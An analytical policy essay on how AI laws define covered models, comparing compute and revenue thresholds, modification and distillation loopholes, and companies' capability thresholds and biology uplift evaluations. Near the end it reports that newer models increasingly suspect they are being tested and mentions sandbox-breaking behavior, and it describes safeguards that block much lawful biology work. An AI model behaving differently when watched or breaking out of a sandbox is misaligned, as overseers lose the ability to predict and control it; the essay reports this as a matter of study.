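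These criteria select different companies. Suppose three companies have each trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each company's finances have not changed for three years. The table shows which of them would have the duties of a large developer.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory spending $2 billion a year on AI research, with no revenue | No | No | Yes |
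| Startup earning $100 million a year from AI and spending $600 million on AI development | No | Yes | No |
| Carmaker with revenue of $50 billion, none from AI, spending $200 million a year on AI | Yes | No | No |

The laboratory is probably the most worrying omission. Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act would cover it, but would also cover the carmaker, which spends far less on AI than the startup.

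The text of the FRONTIER Act sets obligations by operations and dollars, and capability matters only in the risk assessments that follow, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte's co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without him. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

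| Instrument | Functional element | Number | Exemptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Significant generality, wide range of tasks | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, indicative | Research before release; fewer duties for open-source models | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities matching the most advanced models | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, presumption | Rebuttal by the developer | In force |
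| Executive Order 14110 | High performance at tasks that threaten security | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; 10<sup>23</sup> for biological data | None by company size | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Broad data, general output, adaptable | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million revenue for full duties | Public information | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Public information; academic research at New York colleges | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
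| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Public information | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as California | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; tiers of revenue and AI spending | Public information | In House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | "Very large" models | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending (June framework) | Smaller developers | Private draft |

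### Research, open releases and public information

New York's law exempts accredited colleges in the state while they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a public computing consortium. The exemption adds little risk for now, because few universities can spend $140 million on one training run. It also gives colleges little relief, because the law's threshold is already too high to cover most researchers.

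The EU's definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so it seems to exclude a powerful model that a company keeps for its own experiments. The American texts cover such a model because they define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

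The EU Act exempts developers of open-source models from its technical documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under a license that lets anyone use, change and share them. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The US state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no exemption for open-source releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights is an example of a "substantial modification", for which the developer must publish a new report.

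After a release, though, the American laws impose few duties on anyone who downloads the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. This spares thousands of businesses from paperwork, but it also means that someone who runs an open model with its safeguards removed for strangers may have no duties under the Act.

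Under all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a developer may disregard the risk from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model. This exclusion narrows what the risk assessment has to cover, but it does not take any model out of the law. Export law makes a similar exception for published research, and the reasoning is sound for a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook. It is good drafting not to count other foundation models as public sources, because otherwise each company could point out that a competitor's chatbot already gives the same answer.

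The weak point in the exclusion is the phrase "substantially similar form". A beginner who wants to make a weapon may gain most from a model that collects steps from fifty papers, puts them in order and explains why the last attempt failed. Every fact may be public even though no public source offers the same help. A careful developer would count this as a risk, but a less careful one could argue that the exclusion applies. The FRONTIER Act raises the same question by replacing the states' "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This wording is broader in one respect, since it also covers simple help that nobody can get elsewhere, and the bill adds cyber weapons to the list. But the bill makes public availability part of the main test as well as an exclusion. Under the state laws, the developer first judges whether the exclusion applies, and nobody has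 to approve that judgment before the model's release.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Some writers would regulate developers instead of setting thresholds for models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed triggers such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that a compute threshold measures only one property of one product, while many of the risks come from how a company works. A company may protect its model weights poorly, or give an unreleased model too much freedom inside its own systems. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's management and reserves rather than approving each loan. Under a spending threshold, a company also has no reason to design its models to avoid regulation, and a startup can see from its accounts that it is exempt.

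The argument against relying on spending is that it shows what a company could build but not what it has built. A rule based on spending alone would cover a retailer that puts a billion dollars into warehouse robots and product recommendations, but miss a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Spending is also harder for outsiders to check than it sounds, because private companies don't publish accounts and somebody has to decide which salaries and data centers count as AI. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below a threshold could move into a stricter tier by testing its models more thoroughly. And if a model is sold, stolen or openly released, duties based on the original company's size don't transfer with it.

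Whether an AI law should define its coverage by organization or by model depends on the duty. Requirements to secure model weights, protect whistleblowers and plan for emergencies apply to an organization, and its size is a fair guide to whether it can afford them. For a duty to test or report on a model before release, the law has to define which models it covers.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply both tests in sequence. The company tiers matter only after a developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As Schuett's scheme would predict, requiring both reduces over-inclusion and makes under-inclusion worse. These laws exclude the retailer unless it trains a frontier model, but they also exclude a trillion-dollar company that keeps every model below the compute threshold.

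## How well does a compute threshold hold when models are modified, distilled or run for longer?

All the duties in the American state laws, and the stricter ones in the EU's AI Act, depend mainly on how many operations a developer used in training. A threshold of this kind works only while models below it are less dangerous than models above it. Developers now have several ways to make a model more capable with few or no extra training operations.

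### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training compute the most suitable measure then available for picking out models that deserve scrutiny. One reason is that a developer can work it out cheaply. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximation for a language model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

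Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer chooses both quantities, so it can calculate this total before training starts.

Heim and Koessler also argued that the measure is hard to cheat. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker and less dangerous model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Pistillo and colleagues made much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They counted more than 200 models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, compared with two in 2017, and knew of none above 10<sup>26</sup>.

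Neither group claimed that compute measures danger well. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Both groups therefore wanted to use the threshold as a first filter and to decide which safeguards a model needs by studying it more closely.

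Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against compute thresholds in the same year. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooked the limited role thresholds are meant to have.

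The reply works for harmless models that the filter catches, because further tests can clear them, but not for dangerous models that it misses, because nobody has to test those. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many capable models fall below the compute threshold, and the evidence on that has changed a lot since 2024.

Heim and Koessler wrote that outsiders could verify a developer's compute, but this claimed advantage is still unproven in practice. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures. Software can recognize AI training in a data center with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

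### Better algorithms and better data

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute needed to predict text at a given level falls about threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

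If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor *g* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years, which is about 2.1 years at the slow end of Barnett's range and seven months at the fast end. Suppose an ability required 10<sup>26</sup> operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. A year later it would require about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on the slow estimate and less than 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> on the fast one.

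Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, looked for the source of such gains by training small models on different combinations of public training data and published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, so the experiment is weak evidence about the pace at leading companies. The split between data and models is more useful, because a count of operations does not reflect whether the training text was carefully filtered or spam.

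Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That may be fair to the developers, but the law still doesn't cover the model. Regulators could change the threshold, though it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. They would need to lower it to keep covering models with the same ability. Raising it makes sense if models at that level turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings small companies under the rules. Ansari's hardware paper cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>.

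### OpenAI's pre-training record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. A base model is the result of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results.

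Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. This is surprising because of the usual formula for loss, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give as

Loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

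Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can get below, and researchers fit the other letters to data. Because N and D are in the denominators, each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute should therefore lower the loss more and more slowly.

The acceleration's implications for compute thresholds depend on its cause. If OpenAI suddenly used much more compute, its new models are further above the threshold, which works as intended. If its methods improved, other developers may soon match those models with less compute. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automated research, so both explanations may be partly true. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training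 for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI published no compute figures alongside the losses, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from what it did after pre-training.

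### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, says that loss does not reflect this stage at all. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply by IT之家, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The score listed is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests.

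| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, scored 10 points more, while o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and traced them to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, when each began large-scale reinforcement learning.

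Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) usually took about 1% as much compute and recounting after every change would be a burden. But they also reported that changes made after pre-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their advice is now outdated, and the laws are right to count later training too.

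Counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold helps only if it uses many operations. If a developer uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> exceeds the American threshold. If the reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many, the total is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the model is exempt, however much that training improved it.

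The most direct evidence against the American threshold comes from Kaplan, who disclosed, according to IT之家, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. A threshold that misses most of a leading company's models is a poor way to choose which models to regulate. It may still be an adequate way to choose which companies to regulate, because a single model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one model is above it. Anthropic would then need a risk plan, but the duties that attach to each frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold would cover any of these models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

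Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would take account of better algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses. But it would have restrained GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that the limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. And losses are hard to compare between companies that use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft could compare its newest base model with OpenAI's only because both companies divide text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test set.

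### More computing at run time

People can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of independent tries and someone can recognize a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 51% for 14 tries and 90% for 45, with no extra training. Repeated tries work well for computer code, which people can test by running it, but much less well for a laboratory procedure, where each failed try may take weeks.

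Ansari's *Beyond Training* found that the EU's threshold and the 2023 US order both leave out compute used at run time. It suggests that an ability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length, though these numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a result already seen in experiments, that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of run-time compute. Each equal improvement therefore takes several times as much compute as the last. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need enough compute, only large data centers could produce them, and governments could monitor those. A training threshold works least well against a user who needs only one good answer and has enough compute for a long run.

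Legislators couldn't easily add run-time compute to a training threshold, because the amount varies by user and the law classifies a model before anyone uses it. The new US rule on remote access to chips avoids this problem because it counts a data center's capacity, whether customers train models there or run them.

### Specialized biology models

Pistillo and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took minimal compute to train compared with a frontier language model. They conclude that in some fields the compute needed may be so low that a threshold is no practical restriction. In 2022, a drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates in less than six hours.

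The 2023 US order partly addressed small, specialized models by setting a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained on biological data. Lowering that threshold enough to include every worrying model would also cover ordinary university research. Heim and Koessler would leave small, specialized models mainly to other laws, which is reasonable only where such laws exist.

### Distillation

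In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can reach a given ability with less compute because it learns from answers that the teacher's compute-heavy training made possible.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

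People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Comparing models trained with and without a teacher model's outputs, using equal compute, would help settle the question.

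How much distillation contributes to a model's ability matters more for trade policy than for compute thresholds. Even if it is only one factor among several, distillation lowers a student model's operation count without an equal loss of ability, and developers can combine it with better data and algorithms.

### How the rules count a modified model

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a developer's own later training toward the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This threshold is indicative, like the Commission's other numbers. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for one without.

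Because the test is a fraction of the original model's training compute, models trained with more compute get a larger allowance. A company modifying a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could use almost 10<sup>26</sup> without becoming a provider, which is about the American laws' threshold for an entire frontier model. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the limit would be only 10<sup>23</sup>.

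The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, adds later compute to the compute used in the original training. It counts any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. Read literally, this could make a small company a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tunes an open model trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only build on other developers' models. That reading avoids this result, but it also excludes a company that adds a great deal of compute.

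An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a middle course. Pistillo and colleagues explain that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have counted as a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with fewer would have counted as a "derivative" of the original.

### A worked example

Training the model with 1 trillion parameters needed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cost roughly $126 million at the $2 per chip-hour used in the earlier estimates. At the same rate, it would cost roughly $28 million for someone to add 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of reinforcement learning later, and roughly $1.4 million for another developer to train a distilled copy with 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

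| Rule | Base model | More training by the same developer | More training by another company | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> | Covered | Covered | Original developer covered; modifier usually not | Usually not covered |
| State laws and FRONTIER Act, 10<sup>26</sup> | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, counting only pre-training | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

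In the EU, the other company's work is 22% of the original compute, below the one-third threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If that company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it has to use a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, as the threshold instead, and its work is six times that amount. Whether the same modification creates duties can therefore depend on what the original developer disclosed.

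Under the American rules, the later training brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If another company does that training and courts adopt the narrow reading, the rules cover neither company, because the original developer never reached 10<sup>26</sup> and the second company only built on someone else's model.

In the EU, the distilled copy's classification may depend on how much of its training data the teacher generated. Its training compute is above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so it probably has the basic duties of a general-purpose model. But a recital of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in training compute, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A copy with 30 billion parameters would train on about 5.6 trillion tokens. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated all of them, that would take 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 5.6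 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the teacher generated a tenth of them, the total, including the copy's own training, would be about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The copy's developer may be unable to calculate this total without the teacher's size, which companies often keep secret.

### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

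These rules resemble the ones for chemicals. The EU's one-third test looks like the Chemical Weapons Convention's 30% limit for mixtures, and the American method of summing compute is like adding up a plant's production over a year. SB 1047's derivative models were a little like substances chemically related to a scheduled drug.

A small share of a model's training compute can matter more than a small share of a chemical in a mixture, because a diluted chemical is usually weaker and someone has to recover it before using it as a weapon. Fine-tuning often takes a very small share of the training compute, and Ansari found that it can remove a model's safeguards. A distilled copy trained with about 1% of the original's compute may keep far more than 1% of its ability.

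Copying or distilling a model leaves the original in place, so there is no missing quantity to look for, unlike when someone takes chemicals from a declared stock.

The comparison with drug analogues also fails in how derivatives are identified. A laboratory can identify a relative of fentanyl from its molecular structure without knowing who made it. A distilled model can differ from its teacher in size and design, so the best evidence of its origin may be in training records or the teacher's access logs. A structural definition of "derived models" would therefore be hard to enforce. The Analogue Act's other test, similarity of effect, transfers better because it does not depend on a model's origin, but it requires measuring what the model can do.

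## What happens when control depends on what a model can do?

The leading AI companies already apply a test of effect to their own models through published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model's biology capabilities could help someone create dangerous weapons, the company adds protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

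A capability threshold can cover a distilled model as readily as one that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, because it depends only on the model's abilities. But someone has to assess those abilities, and at present that is mostly the company that wants to release the model.

### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The table gives its weapons thresholds as Anthropic restates them in the system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's wording is from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

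| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known chemical or biological weapons) | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | significantly, basic, serious |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | functionally, scarce |
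| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | meaningful |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | reasonably, relevant |
| Google DeepMind, uplift 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | help actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | expected, severe |
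| Google DeepMind, uplift 1 (cyber) | give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause harm on that scale | sufficient, high-impact |

None of the terms in the last column is defined by a number. Any claim that a model helps also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures help against the tools people had in 2021, so a series of small gains eventually adds up to enough to cross the threshold. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could find little change each time. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which is even harder to assess because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how good the defenses are, and no test of the model can measure either.

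Anthropic's two levels match the two biological threats that Wang and colleagues distinguish: beginners making known pathogens and experts developing worse ones. OpenAI also has a higher level for experts. Cyber skills are treated less uniformly. The catastrophic-risk thresholds in the Mythos 5.1 card cover weapons and autonomous AI, while Anthropic tests cyberattack skills in a separate part of its assessment.

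### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is available to all customers and blocks many cybersecurity and biology requests. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer blocks, for approved organizations. Claude Opus, a cheaper model, has recently come close to them in ability.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic had little to decide about CB-1, the lower threshold, because it had already written in the Mythos 5.1 card that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it "conservatively" treats its recent models as if they had. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

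For CB-2, Anthropic argued by comparison. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below the line. The decision therefore rests on the evidence about Mythos 5.1, most of which comes from people working with the model and then scoring it:

- Experts rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median among the biologists was 2. Two chemists put it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.
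- In a 16-hour exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell whose plan was whose.
- Reviewers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also kept returning to the same design however people prompted it.

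The crop exercise comes closest to testing the threshold, and its result counts somewhat against Anthropic's conclusion. With the model's help, generalists largely made up for their lack of specialist training. But they were compared with ordinary specialists, and CB-2 concerns the few best in the world. The task was also a defensive one on paper, so even this test measures the capability only by proxy. The model's errors support the decision better, since people without the relevant expertise tended to carry them forward. But it is hard to say how many such errors a model can make and still count as a substitute for an expert, who also makes some.

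Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Its card reported a new planning exercise with one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. In each scenario, 13 or 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated how new its ideas were.

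The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model was below CB-2 but objects to how Anthropic decides. He says the company collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", without ever specifying what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before release, because each model looks like a modest improvement on the last. The first objection seems right, because the time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and a reader of the card cannot tell whether saving 30 or even 100 days would have crossed the threshold.

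An outside review on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, criticizes the automated tests. Anthropic had added no new ones for CB-2 since at least late May. In one test of RNA sequence design, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the comparison understates the model's ability, although a better score would not have resolved the complaints about the model's judgment.

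*Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, makes another criticism, that a single end point biases decisions toward "not crossed" because nobody can prove a crossing from partial evidence. Intermediate warning levels would let partial evidence affect decisions. In practice, Anthropic has acted as though it had such a level. It found that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 had crossed the threshold but gave both the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced with the previous generation, so the finding made little difference to users.

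### A threshold that moved

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 four months before the Opus 5.5 decision. Under the earlier version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 26, 2026, a model has met the threshold only if it can substitute for top specialists. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

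The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, replied that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and so weakens the policy. He is right, because a model that replaces a scarce specialist also significantly helps a team, but a model can significantly help a team without replacing anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, more fairly lists the change as an updated threshold. Mowshowitz also disputed the assumption that a shortage of leading experts is the only obstacle that matters. A competent team might be short of time or of knowledge in a neighboring field, and a model that supplied either would add to the danger.

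Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic released Mythos 5. A copy of the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and acknowledges that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes close to conceding that the model crossed the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, and it kept strict safeguards on the public version. But a company regulated by statute could not have changed the test two weeks before a release.

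### Trials with novices

Expert ratings are a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model. An uplift trial tests this by giving one group the model and a control group only ordinary resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers that had reported such a trial for biological weapons. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

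A later, similar trial found large effects. *Section 2*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports mean scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using that model as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview's help still had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Opus 4.6.

These trials tested writing, but someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested hands-on work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared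 with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate from under 7% to about 22% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Unlike the main result, the secondary results leaned in AI's favor. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the control group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

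The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over one summer. It does not settle what later models can do, because the participants finished in August 2025, fifteen months before Mythos 5.2, and people have since become more practiced at working with AI. It also has no bearing on CB-2, which concerns experts. Repeating the trial for every release would be difficult. It took a summer to run and about six more months to publish, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 five months after Mythos 5.

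Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that models also increasingly suspect they are being tested, and that the two 5.2 versions do so more often than any other recent Claude model. According to the article, Anthropic says this makes the models' real-world behavior harder to predict.

### Blocking a class of requests

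Once a company decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, it must also define which requests to block. Anthropic defined them broadly for Fable. Fable's classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, block most biology research tasks, along with exploit writing and penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defenses, normally with the owner's permission). An older, weaker model then answers instead. This inconveniences a lawful user less than a refusal would, but someone with a hard research question may have chosen Fable because it is more capable.

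Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged at the June launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Because few people want to build weapons, nearly all the blocks fall on lawful users even at a modest rate. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions, they would trigger in 50,000 of a million sessions, and at most 100 of those would be malicious.

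In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that the launch version blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and added that a known interest in biology could plausibly lead to a refusal of everything. The post is a polemic and gives no count, but others noticed the same problem. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but still defends the decision. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so without Fable people would have had the weaker Opus model for all their questions, not just 5% of them. This is a fair answer for most customers, but it is less help to a virologist, whose questions are mostly in the 5%.

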